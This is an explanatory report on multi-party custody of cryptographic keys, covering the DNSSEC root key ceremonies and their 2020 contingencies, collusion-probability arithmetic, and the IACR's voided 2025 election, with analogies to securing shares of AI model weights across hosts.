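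The card industry has since written a standard specifically for managing keys. According to *PCI KMO v1.0* (2026) by usd, a consultancy that audits payment companies and so has an interest in the subject, the PCI council published the standard's final text in September 2026. The PIN standard remains in force, and companies cannot yet obtain certification under the new one. usd writes that security incidents in payments rarely result from weak algorithms and much more often from unclear responsibilities, poor separation of roles and similar failings in how people handle keys.

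The new standard also covers HSMs that a cloud provider runs for its customers, where staff from both the provider and the customer may be involved with the same keys. usd expects auditors to ask for a clear description, with proof, of which organisation is responsible for what. That would bring both organisations into one audit, though usd doesn't mention any requirement to check whether anyone works for both.

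## The DNSSEC root key: who holds what, and the odds of collusion

Two organisations hold keys that sign the top level of the internet's naming system, and a written rule bars anyone with a role in access to one key from having a role in access to the other. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit that coordinates internet names, holds one key through an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI). Verisign, a company that maintains the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .org, holds the other. An owner of model weights would want much the same rule for two hosts of weight shares.

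### What the root key signs

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a server. A lookup starts from a master list, the root zone, which gives the addresses of the servers responsible for each top-level domain. An attacker who slips a false answer into the lookup can send people to a fake site, so extensions called DNSSEC add digital signatures to the answers. Duane Wessels of Verisign explains in *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (CircleID, 2023) that Verisign signs the root zone whenever its contents change, using a key that it replaces every three months. ICANN uses its own key, usually called the root key, only to sign the list of current keys, including Verisign's. The servers that check signatures already have the public half of the root key, and they accept Verisign's key because it is on the list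 signed with the root key. Anyone able to use the root key could therefore approve their own key in place of Verisign's and sign false records for any top-level domain.

ICANN seldom replaces the root key, because every server that checks signatures then needs the new public key. The root zone has been signed since 2010. According to ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), ICANN first replaced the key in 2018 and scheduled the second replacement for 11 October 2026.

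### Seven people and three barriers

ICANN keeps a complete copy of the root key in HSMs at each of two sites, one in Culpeper, Virginia, and the other on the US West Coast. The table lists the people who control access, as set out in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022). PTI runs IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, for ICANN.

| Role | What the person controls | Number of people | Can serve both sites? |
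|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Entry, together with a witness, and a guard key for the deposit boxes | At least 2 per site | Yes |
| Internal witness | Entry, together with an administrator | At least 2 per site | Yes |
| Safe controller 1 | Combination of the safe that contains the HSMs | 2 per site | No |
| Safe controller 2 | Combination of the safe that contains the deposit boxes | 2 per site | No |
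| Crypto officer | Key to one deposit box | 7 per site | No |
| Recovery share holder | One share of the key that decrypts the backups | 7 in total | Yes |

Trained staff fill the first four roles, and outside volunteers fill the last two. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) describes three barriers between these people and the key.

1. An administrator and a witness must enter the safe room together. It is a cage that opens only from the ceremony room, and nobody may be alone in either.
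2. One controller of each kind must open a safe. The first safe contains the HSMs, and the second contains small deposit boxes, each with one crypto officer's smart card inside.
3. Three of the seven crypto officers must open their boxes. As with the Illinois company's safe deposit boxes in 1914, each box needs two keys. The officer has one and the administrator has the other.

The three cards then activate an HSM. The process takes at least seven people, and none of them sees the root key, which leaves an HSM only in encrypted form. Colluders would be more likely to have the HSM sign a false list of keys on the spot than to steal the root key.

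A crypto officer takes home a metal key but leaves the card in a box, inside a locked safe in a guarded cage, so a burglar who stole the key would still have to reach the box. Once out of their boxes, the cards have little protection. The payment card industry has each custodian choose a PIN out of the others' sight, but IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the same PIN for every card and prints it in the document. IANA has in effect chosen to rely on boxes, safes and witnesses, and to avoid the risk of an officer forgetting a PIN.

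Recovery share holders keep their cards at home or in a nearby bank. If every HSM failed, staff could restore the root key from encrypted backups in the equipment safes, but five of the seven share holders would first have to bring their cards and rebuild the decryption key. IANA's policy forbids any one person or organisation from holding the whole decryption key. To steal the root key this way, a thief would need an administrator, a witness and a safe controller to reach a backup, and five share holders to decrypt it.

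Once a year, each share holder must prove that they still have their card. When a share holder resigns, the successor receives the same card in its sealed bag. A secret copy made years ago would therefore still work, and the seal is the main evidence that nobody has made one. Crypto officers are easier to replace safely, because staff can change the lock on the box.

### An afternoon in Culpeper

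ICANN signed Verisign's keys for the first quarter of 2027 at its 63rd key-signing ceremony, on 12 November 2026. The ceremony was scheduled for 1 p.m. to 5:30 p.m., according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63*. A routine ceremony goes roughly as follows.

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends ICANN a file containing the keys it wants signed. The file divides the coming quarter into nine slots of about ten days.
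2. The administrator and witness take the safe controllers and crypto officers into the safe room. A second administrator and a second witness stay in the ceremony room so that nobody there is alone.
3. The controllers open the safes, and the officers open their boxes with the administrator. They bring out an HSM, a laptop, the officers' cards and a disc with the laptop's operating system, which nobody can overwrite.
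4. The administrator starts the laptop from the disc and connects it to the HSM. Neither has any connection to a network. Three officers' cards, inserted one at a time, activate the HSM.
5. The administrator loads Verisign's file from a USB drive. The laptop calculates a fingerprint of the file and displays it as 32 words. One fingerprint from 2022 began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur".
6. A representative of Verisign proves their identity and employment, then reads out the words from Verisign's own record. The others compare them with the screen. If anyone had altered the file on the way, the words would differ.
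7. The HSM signs nine sets of keys, one for each slot. No signature lasts longer than 21 days, and neighbouring ones overlap.
8. Staff switch off the HSM. The participants seal the equipment and cards in numbered bags and lock them away before anyone may leave.
9. ICANN returns the signatures to Verisign, usually the next day, and Verisign publishes them slot by slot over the quarter.

Most ceremonies take three to four hours, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. At the 63rd ceremony, the root key was still being replaced, so staff ran the signing program four times: once for the next stage of the replacement, once to let ICANN prolong the current stage, and twice to let it back out.

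IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* also requires an outside auditor to attend. Members of the public can apply to watch in person or follow the live broadcast, and afterwards IANA publishes the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the logs and the laptop's operating system. A serving crypto officer wrote in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that every ceremony ends with a review of what could go better. After one review, staff added a plastic shield so that nobody could visually inspect the contacts of a memory card. (APNIC is the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.)

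The root key is therefore used for only a few hours each quarter, and at least three crypto officers must be present whenever the HSM is active. Verisign's key is used every day, so it is more like a weight share on a running server. Verisign's practice statement (2024) requires at least three holders of secret shares to activate the key. After that, an HSM on Verisign's network can sign the root zone largely automatically. Physical or logical access to the HSM requires two trusted people, and nobody with physical access may hold a secret share.

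A host of a weight share could copy this by having different people control access to the server cabinet and the credentials that start the server. The share would still be exposed in the server's memory while it runs.

### Volunteers from 17 countries

IANA calls the crypto officers and recovery share holders trusted community representatives. They come from the technical community that runs and studies the DNS, and their presence is meant to give outsiders a reason to trust the root key. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 in active roles and 12 in reserve. The active ones come from 17 countries:

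- The officers for Culpeper come from Australia, Chile, the Czech Republic, Sri Lanka, Sweden, the United States and Zimbabwe.
- The officers for the West Coast site come from Brazil, Germany, Iceland, Mauritius, the Philippines, Sweden and Tanzania.
- The recovery share holders come from China, the Czech Republic, Denmark, New Zealand, Trinidad and Tobago and, in two cases, the United States.

Any three officers who activate an HSM therefore come from three different countries.

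A volunteer first sends in a statement of interest. When a place opens, IANA reviews the statements on file against the seven requirements in its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*. Candidates need integrity and sound judgment, an understanding of the DNS, familiarity with the bodies that run it, and spoken and written English. They must be willing to serve without pay, although IANA offers a stipend and help with travel costs. They should add to the group's cultural and geographic diversity, and they may not come from an organisation affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign. Those selected must pass a background check and sign an agreement and a declaration of honesty.

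A crypto officer who attends no ceremony in a year can lose the position. IANA may also retire an officer after five years, but it replaces no more than one per ceremony for length of service. Some stay much longer, such as Subramanian Moonesamy of Mauritius, an officer since 2010. Recovery share holders have no term limit, and three of the seven have also served since 2010.

The ban on affiliates keeps the volunteers independent of ICANN, PTI and Verisign, the three organisations that manage the root zone, but it does less to keep them independent of each other. IANA's practice statement describes them as "organizationally separate parties", which could mean separate from one another or only from those three organisations. The selection criteria do not bar two volunteers from working for the same university or registry. The volunteers also come from one professional community, in which many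 people know each other.

IANA publishes each representative's name and country, which makes it easier for criminals to decide whom to threaten. The Brink's-Mat gang had an insider's help in deciding that. But criminals who wanted the root key would have to coerce people on several continents and then get past ICANN's staff. Publishing the names also lets anyone look up a crypto officer's employer and object if it is Verisign.

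### Which roles one person may not combine

IANA's practice statement allows each trusted person only one trusted role. Without this rule, four people could activate an HSM instead of seven, because Ana could serve as administrator, witness and both kinds of safe controller, and would need only three officers to join her. The rule also covers system administrators, who maintain the cameras and door locks. An administrator of the access system who was also a safe controller would be well placed to hide a visit to the safe.

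ICANN also keeps some of the staff at its two sites apart. Nobody may be a crypto officer at both or a safe controller at both. This separation raises the risk of collusion for ICANN's key, but would lower it for a model split between two hosts. ICANN's sites have copies of one key, so a thief needs to corrupt people at only one of them, and separate staff give the thief a second group to try. If the chance of finding enough corrupt people at a site is one in 1,000, having separate groups at two sites raises it to about two in 1,000. If two hosts had different shares of a model, both needed to rebuild it, the chance of finding enough corrupt people at both would be one in a million.

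Having separate officers for each site makes ICANN more resilient. If illness or a cancelled flight kept several Culpeper officers away, the other site would still have its own seven. Administrators and witnesses may serve both sites, presumably because staffing each site separately would take more employees.

Under a rule worded identically in ICANN's and Verisign's practice statements, personnel who take part in multi-party access to the root key may not take part in multi-party access to Verisign's key, or vice versa. This rule is the one that resembles a ban on shared staff between hosts.

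A thief could forge records with either key, so the two keys are not shares of one secret. Keeping the staff who handle one key apart from those who handle the other is separation of duties. Verisign prepares a list of keys and vouches for it, and ICANN checks the list before signing. Someone with a role at both organisations could put a false key on the list at Verisign and then help approve it at ICANN. To enforce the separation, someone must compare the names of the staff at the two organisations.

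Neither practice statement describes such a comparison. Both organisations confirm a candidate's previous employment, take up references and check credit records. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2022) requires a manager to review the list of administrators, witnesses, safe controllers and system administrators every year, but does not mention Verisign's list. Community representatives sign a declaration that they have not committed fraud, theft or similar offences. The declaration contains no question about their employer.

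Different outside auditors examine the two organisations every year. ICANN's auditor must be independent of ICANN, PTI, Verisign and Verisign's auditor, which protects each audit from a conflict of interest. As a result, neither auditor would see both lists of names unless the organisations exchanged them. Verisign's detailed guide to its own key ceremonies is confidential.

The rule probably still holds. Few people have these roles, and a full-time ICANN employee could hardly hide a job at Verisign. IANA names its volunteers and publishes footage of its staff at work. The most likely exception is a contractor, because both organisations let contractors fill trusted roles in limited circumstances. An honest contractor would mention the other client, and a reference might reveal it otherwise. An organisation hosting weight shares could rely much less on dual roles coming to light, since it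 may have hundreds of privileged staff whom the public never sees.

### Testing the one-in-a-million claim

IANA designed the required combinations of people so that the probability of finding a colluding group is less than one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The practice statement includes neither the calculation nor any evidence for the 5%, but the number of people in each role is enough to reconstruct the calculation for one site.

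Each of the four staff roles has two people, and a thief needs one dishonest person in each role. The chance that both people in a role are honest is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the chance that at least one is dishonest is 0.0975. The chance that all four roles have at least one dishonest person is 0.0975⁴, or about 90 in a million.

The thief also needs three of the seven crypto officers. The chance that exactly three are dishonest is 35 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴, because there are 35 ways to choose three people from seven. Adding the much smaller chances of four or more gives 0.00376. Multiplying this by the result for the staff gives 0.34 in a million, so IANA's claim is correct on these assumptions. The recovery route adds almost nothing, because the chance of finding five dishonest share holders and the three staff who could reach a backup is about six in a billion.

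The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumptions | Chance of a colluding group, per million |
|---|---|
| Two people in each staff role, 5% dishonest | 0.34 |
| As above, but four administrators and four witnesses | 1.2 |
| Those four and four serve both sites, which otherwise have separate people | 2.5 |
| One site, two people in each staff role, 10% dishonest | 33 |
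| As in the first row, plus a 1% chance that one cause corrupts all the staff | 38 |
| As in the first row, plus a 1% chance that one cause corrupts everyone | About 10,000 |

The second row uses IANA's preferred staffing of four administrators and four witnesses, who can serve either site, instead of the minimum of two of each. As with the card industry's backup custodians, each extra person is someone else a thief could approach, and this raises the chance of a colluding group to just over one in a million. Counting both sites doubles that chance. These differences are small, and they matter little because nobody knows the true rate of dishonesty precisely. Doubling the assumed rate to 10% makes a colluding group almost 100 times more likely, because seven people have to be dishonest at once.

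### What independence assumes

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if people's honesty is independent, meaning that learning Ana is dishonest doesn't change the chance that Ben is. We learn little about Ben if Ana would steal because of her gambling debts. But if she would steal because their manager has asked her to, Ben has probably been asked too. His chance of taking part is then much higher than 5%, so multiplying gives the wrong answer.

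Even a small chance of a shared cause can outweigh every other risk of collusion. If there is a 1% chance that some event corrupts everyone at once, and people are otherwise independent, the total chance of collusion is 1% plus a fraction of a millionth. Adding a third safe or an eighth officer would not lower the 1%, because the same event would corrupt them too. To keep the total below one in a million, ICANN would need to know that the chance of any such event was less than about 0.7 in a million, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that.

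The staff roles are the most likely to be compromised together by a single cause. PTI uses ICANN's staff, buildings and equipment, so the administrator, witness and safe controllers probably have the same employer. PTI's president or its security team chooses the administrator for each ceremony. Unlike the card industry's rules for custodians, the practice statement doesn't limit how many of these four people may report to the same manager.

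Outside crypto officers are valuable for this reason. If a shared cause corrupts all the staff but leaves the officers independent, a thief still needs three of the seven officers to be dishonest, which reduces the chance from 1% to about 38 in a million. Four more ICANN employees with keys would not have given this protection. An owner choosing hosts for weight shares should likewise care more about what the hosts have in common than about how many custodians each one appoints.

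Some causes could affect volunteers and staff together, such as action by the US government. Both sites are in the United States, so it has authority over all the HSMs and over the officers while they are there. The crypto officer who wrote for APNIC worried mainly that the government could stop foreign officers from entering the country, and raised the possibility of a site near ICANN's office in Geneva or Singapore. That would make it harder for one government to block the ceremonies, but it would also put a complete copy of the key within a second government's reach. If the sites held shares of the key instead of copies, adding a second country would make both theft and seizure harder.

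Faulty software is another shared cause. If someone tampered with the signing program, seven honest people could follow the script perfectly and still approve a false key. Reading out the 32 words helps only if the laptop displays the fingerprint of the file it will actually sign. ICANN publishes the operating system so that outsiders can inspect it, and requires an external review of critical code.

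The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. It gives the chance that enough people in the necessary roles are dishonest, but they would also have to find each other. An administrator who approached the wrong crypto officer would probably be reported to the police. Someone who is dishonest in small matters might also refuse to help subvert the internet's naming system on camera. If the people in these roles were independent and had little idea whom to trust, the true chance of a theft would be well below 0.34 in a million.

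The same arithmetic gives much worse results for a typical data centre. Suppose hosts A and B each have 50 privileged staff, each of whom can copy the host's share alone. If 5% of staff are dishonest, the chance that a host has at least one dishonest person is 92%, and the chance that both hosts do is 85%. Even if only one person in 1,000 is dishonest, the chance that both hosts have one is about one in 400. The root key has better odds because it has few custodians and several of them must act together. To get similar odds, a host would have to cut the number of people with access and require them to act in groups.

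### Getting in without the officers

The calculation also assumes that every barrier stays in place, but staff can get into a deposit box without its officer. If an officer's key is unavailable, IANA's procedure is to force the box open at a witnessed ceremony. In a declared disaster, ICANN's management can approve other departures from the rules, as it did in 2020. Four corrupt employees with access to both safes could force the boxes open with the same tools without permission, and the PIN for the cards is public. On IANA's assumptions, the chance that four such people exist is about 90 in a million, rather than 0.34 in a million.

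Staff who broke into the boxes would have trouble hiding it, because cameras and door logs record every visit and the officers would find the damage at the next ceremony. The officers are therefore more likely to detect such a break-in than to prevent it. Detection is still useful for a signing key, because ICANN can replace a key that it knows or suspects someone has misused. It aims to be able to create and publish an interim root key within 48 hours, although every server that checks signatures would then have to adopt it. Detection helps less with model weights, because a stolen copy will keep working even if the owner changes the locks and issues new shares.

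## The DNSSEC root key in operation: breakdowns, exceptions and staffing

ICANN created the first root key at a ceremony in June 2010 and held its 63rd ceremony in November 2026. For almost ten years, staff solved every problem on the day it arose. They kept the day after each ceremony free as a standby but never used it, according to *Root KSK Management in 2020*, a presentation by the president of PTI (Davies, 2020). Then two ceremonies in a row went wrong. In February 2020 a safe would not open, and in April the pandemic kept the crypto officers at home.

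### Twenty hours with a drill

The 40th ceremony was scheduled for 12 February 2020 at the West Coast site in El Segundo, California. The day before, staff were replacing the locks on both safes because the manufacturer was retiring the old model. The first replacement went smoothly. The second lock accepted the combination, but its bolt did not move. Staff could not see inside, so they also had to consider whether the safe controller had misdialled.

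Both of the safe's controllers depended on the same lock, so ICANN's real backup was its second site, a complete replica in Culpeper. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said publicly that the ceremony could move there if necessary.

The crypto officers had planned to stay for two days, but three of them, the minimum needed to activate an HSM, were able to stay longer. One described the wait in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). The manufacturer's remedy for a failed lock was to drill it out. A locksmith expected this to take a few hours, but it took about 20, spread over two days, partly because the drilling set off the lock's defences against tampering. According to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed*, ICANN paid for three extra nights in hotels, and staff guarded the room in shifts. The ceremony took place on the evening of Saturday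 15 February.

The episode gave ICANN a realistic test of the safe. A professional with the right tools, the manufacturer's instructions and no need to be quiet took 20 hours to get in, so a burglar would have trouble doing it unnoticed. But corrupt safe controllers could open the safe with the combinations they already know.

The delay did no harm because each ceremony produces signatures for the following quarter, and those were not needed until 1 April. IANA's current procedure requires a ceremony to take place at least 33 days before the quarter begins. A host that serves a model has no such reserve, so if its staff cannot reach the weight share after a failure, the model stops working until they can.

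### Keys in the post

The 41st ceremony was due on 23 April 2020 in Culpeper. ICANN spreads its officers around the world to make collusion harder, but Davies observed that in a pandemic this dispersal was "your worst enemy when recovering from this kind of threat". The existing signatures would expire at the start of July. After that, servers that check signatures would start rejecting answers, and people who relied on those servers would lose access to websites and email.

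ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) set out four options, in order of preference.

| Option | Who would take part | When ICANN would give up on it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The usual people, in Culpeper on 23 April | If the president of PTI doubted that enough could come |
| B | Only people based in the United States | If they could not meet by 8 May |
| C | Only people based in Los Angeles, in El Segundo | If they could not meet by 19 June |
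| D | Nobody, because ICANN would stop signing the root zone | Last resort |

Option B had no margin for illness, because exactly three of Culpeper's seven officers lived in the United States. Only two of those three were free on 23 April. Option D would have required a campaign to persuade operators around the world to turn off signature checking. ICANN considered this option very unlikely, but expected it to cause outages wherever operators missed the message and thought it might destroy trust in DNSSEC.

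Davies also listed the option of appointing new officers who could still travel, which would have kept outsiders in the room. But in IANA's normal handover, the outgoing officer opens the deposit box while the successor watches. A new officer would therefore have needed either the outgoing officer, who couldn't travel, or another locksmith to open the box.

The board approved the plan on 16 April. According to ICANN's *Minutes* (2020), Davies told the directors that ICANN intended to use option C.

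1. Four of the seven El Segundo officers wrapped their deposit-box keys in opaque material, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and sent them to four different employees in the Los Angeles area. Three keys would have been enough, so the fourth was a spare.
2. The employees kept the bags sealed until the ceremony, where each officer could check by video that the key had arrived in the condition in which it left.
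3. Acting as surrogates, the employees used the keys to reach the officers' smart cards, which activated the HSM.
4. The officers watched from home and could interrupt on a private video call. Verisign and the outside auditor also watched remotely.
5. Under the plan for returning the keys, staff would wrap them the same way and give them to four employees, each of whom would separately arrange a courier to one officer.

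Everyone in the room worked for ICANN or PTI. ICANN had suspended the separation between its staff and the outside officers who normally must be present before anyone can use the root key. The number of people needed to activate the HSM had not fallen, but they now had a common employer, so a single cause that corrupted all the staff would have been enough to allow misuse of the key.

The officers kept a veto, because each could refuse to post a key. If five of the seven had refused, staff would have had only two cards and would have had to force open a box to get a third. ICANN had considered drilling the boxes instead of having the keys posted, and it had already drilled two in earlier years when officers resigned. Posting the keys removed some evidence, however, because a box opened with its own key does not show the damage that drilling leaves. If the surrogates had secretly used the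 keys before the ceremony, the broken seals on the bags would have been an important clue, along with the site's cameras and door logs.

Some people in the industry thought this was too great a concession. On a mailing list for DNS operators, Sergey Myasoedov warned that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, replied that ICANN might have no choice and asked what would reduce the concern. ICANN made the remaining controls easier to see by streaming the ceremony live and promising to publish the footage and other records as usual. These measures would have made misuse during the ceremony difficult to hide, but they offered less protection in the preceding days, when the keys were in the post or with ICANN's employees.

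ICANN, whose employees gained access under the exception, also approved it. An internal committee revised the practice statement on 6 April, ten days before the board voted, and did not have to hold a formal public consultation. Staff consulted the officers, the auditor, Verisign and the wider technical community, and the plan seems to have been reasonable. But hosts of weight shares would need a stricter arrangement, in which the model's owner or an outside auditor has to approve any exception a host requests.

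If an epidemic left host A short of custodians, engineers at host B would be the obvious surrogates because they would already know the system, but each of them would then have access to two shares. It would be safer to train and vet in advance reserve custodians who work for neither host.

Temporary access must also end. ICANN's arrangement was due to end when the keys went back to their owners, but the cryptocurrency network Ronin left a temporary delegation in place that later helped a thief. Even when a metal key is returned, someone may have copied it. In 2022 IANA added a procedure for keys that may have been disclosed, under which staff replace the lock or move the officer's card to another box.

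### Nine months of signatures

At the April ceremony, staff signed Verisign's keys for three quarters instead of one, so that nobody would have to meet again in 2020. ICANN kept the later signatures in storage and released them to Verisign one quarter at a time.

Signing so far ahead carries a risk: if someone stole one of Verisign's keys before its quarter began, ICANN's signature approving it would already exist. IANA's procedure now requires staff to seal physical copies of any extra signatures in tamper-evident bags and to encrypt digital copies.

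The disruption lasted longer than ICANN had hoped. In February 2021 it again signed nine months' worth of keys, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, a list of past and planned events. The next ceremony took place that October, and ICANN returned to four a year in 2022.

Moving to El Segundo had removed the need for flights, but ICANN still depended on other organisations. The company that provides the buildings for its key facilities could have closed them, and local authorities could have banned the gathering. ICANN discussed with the US government the possibility of special guidance to keep access open. A landlord is easy to overlook when listing who controls a key, because it holds no credentials. If two hosts rent space from the same landlord, both could lose access to their shares on the same day.

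### The people it takes

IANA's 2022 procedure requires at least 35 people for the two sites, of whom 14 are staff and 21 are outside volunteers. IANA prefers to have four each of administrators, witnesses and system administrators, which would raise the total to 41.

A routine signing needs at least nine of them: the seven who activate the HSM, a second witness and a system administrator. Less frequent tasks can require many more people, as the table shows.

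| Task | Fewest people in trusted roles |
|---|---|
| Replace a crypto officer | 5 |
| Sign a quarter's keys | 9 |
| Rebuild the key that decrypts the backups | 14 |
| Issue new shares of that key | 16 |
| Set up the first HSM that uses a new backup key | 20 |

Four routine ceremonies a year require 36 attendances. If everyone also keeps the standby day free, the total is 72 working days, excluding travel and preparation. Crypto officers make at least 12 of the attendances, and most of them have to fly in from abroad. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, planning for each ceremony begins six months ahead, so with a ceremony every three months, staff are usually preparing two at once.

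The volunteers have no contractual duty to attend. ICANN has seven officers at each site and needs only three, which gives it some protection against absences, but in April 2020 the same travel restrictions affected most of them at once. More officers in distant countries would have helped little, but a few living within driving distance could have kept people from outside ICANN present at the ceremony.

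The two sites are expensive to build and run, Davies writes, and each needs staff nearby. ICANN has considered whether to add more. Extra sites would make it easier to hold a ceremony when travel is difficult, but would give attackers more places to try. Each site would also stand idle for longer, going about a year between ceremonies if four sites took turns, compared with about six months for the current two. A longer gap would give an intruder more time before anyone opened the safes, and equipment faults could go unnoticed.

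*Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (Lansing, 2020) quotes a message in which Davies said that ICANN's outside auditors had given an unqualified opinion (one without reservations) every year since 2010. These opinions are evidence that staff follow the procedures, but not that the custodians are independent of each other.

ICANN's board expected the 2020 contingency plan to have no material effect on the budget beyond normal operating costs. The plan's main drawback was a temporary loss of independence.

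### Custodians who stay

One of Culpeper's original crypto officers served for 15 years, until a successor took over in November 2025. IANA has been slow to use its power to retire officers after five years. Its list of ceremonies shows five replacements of volunteers between 2013 and 2017, then none for more than four years. ICANN had planned two replacements for April 2020 but dropped them to keep the ceremony short. The next replacements came in May 2022, and by the end of 2025 there had been 14 replacements in a group of 21.

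Experienced officers know what a normal ceremony looks like and are more likely to notice if something is wrong. Long service also means fewer handovers, each of which takes up part of a ceremony and gives one more person a key. But officers who meet regularly for 15 years get to know each other and the staff well, which might give a corrupt insider a much better idea of whom to approach.

Staff turnover is easier for ICANN to handle than it would be for a host of model weights. ICANN can change a departing officer's lock, but a host's departing administrator may have had months to copy a share. Higher turnover at the host would require the owner to issue new shares more often.

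### New machines and a new key

HSMs wear out and manufacturers stop supporting them, so ICANN also has to replace them. Staff must guard the old ones until they erase the root key from them. ICANN introduced a new backup HSM at Culpeper in November 2025 and another at El Segundo in February 2026. It destroyed two old HSMs at Culpeper in April 2026 and two at El Segundo in August. The four had been in service for between four and a half and seven years.

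Retiring an HSM takes the same nine people as a routine signing. They erase the device, check that it has reset, and may then physically destroy it. For a host of weight shares, the equivalent would be erasing every disk that had held a readable share. A large data centre replaces disks too often to assemble nine people each time, so it would have to encrypt the disks or find a less demanding way to have two people witness their destruction.

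The first change of the root key, planned for October 2017, took place a year late because ICANN saw confusing signals about whether servers were ready. ICANN then wanted to change the key every three years, but the second change came eight years after the first. In 2020 it paused planning for future changes to concentrate on the two troubled ceremonies. It created a replacement key in April 2023 but later abandoned it. In 2024 it created another at a ceremony that also introduced a new generation of HSMs.

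Couriers carry encrypted copies of a new key to the other site, and IANA's procedure advises them not to travel as a group. Every courier initials each package and checks the seals on arrival. An owner delivering weight shares to hosts could use similar checks, but would also have to make sure that no courier handled shares for two hosts.

ICANN published the new key in January 2025, 21 months before it was due to start signing, so that servers could learn to trust it. The new key could also have served as a standby if the old one had failed. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives this as one reason for the long wait. In 2020 Davies had suggested keeping a standby key in a different place from the main one, so that one disaster could not affect both. The new key gave only part of that protection, because ICANN kept it at the same two sites, under the same custodians.

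The new key began signing on 11 October 2026, as planned. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change was complete and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German newsletter report, found no major outages in the first days. It did find that one administrator's older mail servers could no longer look up signed domains, which left emails undelivered, and that a home router's software recognised only the old key.

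ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the root zone in March. At a two-day ceremony at the end of April, staff are due to delete it from the HSMs, create the next key and introduce six more HSMs.

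## The cryptographers' election that one lost key annulled

ICANN had more officers than it needed at each site and a backup site, but the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the learned society that runs cryptography's main conferences, had no spare key holder. In November 2025, its members had just finished a month of online voting for new leaders. Three trustees each held a secret key, and counting the votes required all three. One trustee, Moti Yung, had lost his key, so nobody could read the result.

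The IACR's election was for three directors and four officers (IACR, 2025). Voting closed on 16 November. On 21 November the association voided the election and opened a new one, which ran until 20 December with the same candidates and electoral roll. The association called the loss of the key "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", as quoted in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* (Turner, 2025). Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the outgoing president, took his place. For the rerun, the association required two keys out of three and promised the trustees clearer written procedures.

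### How three keys make one

The association used Helios, a free voting program that runs in a web browser. In Helios the trustees create their own keys, so nobody ever has the complete secret. *REACTIVE*, a paper on election trustees by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, describes this method, a form of additive sharing. Small numbers on a dial of 23 can show how it works.

1. Each trustee picks a secret number and publishes 2 raised to that power. If the secrets are 3, 4 and 9, the trustees publish 8, 16 and 6, because 2⁹ is 512, which wraps to 6.
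2. Each trustee proves that they know the secret behind their published number, without revealing it. Otherwise the last one to publish could choose a number that gave them sole control of the combined key.
3. Anyone can multiply the published numbers to get 768, which wraps to 9. Voters' browsers encrypt their votes with this public key. The matching secret key is the sum of the trustees' secrets, which nobody ever calculates.
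4. After the vote, Helios multiplies together all the encrypted votes for a candidate. This produces an encrypted total, which consists of two numbers, say 13 and 16.
5. Each trustee raises the 13 to the power of their own secret, which gives 12, 18 and 3. These three results multiply to 648, which wraps to 4. Dividing 16 by 4 leaves 4, or 2², so the candidate has two votes.

If the third trustee has lost the secret 9, the other two can compute only 12 × 18. Without the last factor, the total could be anything. With numbers this small, they could find the missing secret by trying every possibility, but Helios uses numbers hundreds of digits long.

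### Why the association required all three

The association said in its statement, which Gutmann (2025) copied to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*, that the aim was to ensure that "no two trustees could collude" to learn the outcome or the contents of individual votes. Colluding trustees could decrypt individual ballots or look at the running total before voting closed. Some commentators took the statement to mean rigging the vote, but trustees would have trouble changing the result because anyone can check a Helios count without the secret keys.

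The association also said that the trustees had acted in accordance with its bylaws. But IACR's *Bylaws of the International Association For Cryptologic Research* (2025), in the version put to members that October, requires only that at least three board members run the election and at least two independent people verify the count. It doesn't require every committee member to take part in decryption. That requirement came from the Helios software, which, as the association ran it, could not decrypt with fewer than all the keys. Matt Bernhard, who works on voting systems, was fairly sure that other developers had added the ability to do so to their own versions, as he said on the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025).

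Benaloh and colleagues describe a way to get the same effect without changing the software. Three trustees sit at a table, and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Each trustee then has two keys, and any two trustees together have all three. The association may have done something similar, since it described its new threshold as a mechanism "for the management of private keys".

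The rerun filled the posts before the old terms ended on 31 December. The IACR's board list shows seven elected officers and directors with terms from 2026 to 2028, five of them in the posts they already held. Nobody can tell whether the first vote would have had the same result, because those ballots are still encrypted. The rerun tested the spare key only if a trustee was missing from the second count.

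The lost key did little direct harm. In the association's 2022 election, which also used Helios, members cast 645 votes (IACR, 2022). One member estimated online that voting again would take 10 to 15 minutes. With a similar turnout, the repeat vote would have taken members between 110 and 160 hours in total, on top of a month's delay.

### The price of a spare key

Suppose each trustee has a 2% chance of losing their key, which is plausible given the association's record. It stopped using paper ballots after 2008 and holds an election every year, so if each election had three trustees, those trustees have held about 50 keys and lost at least one.

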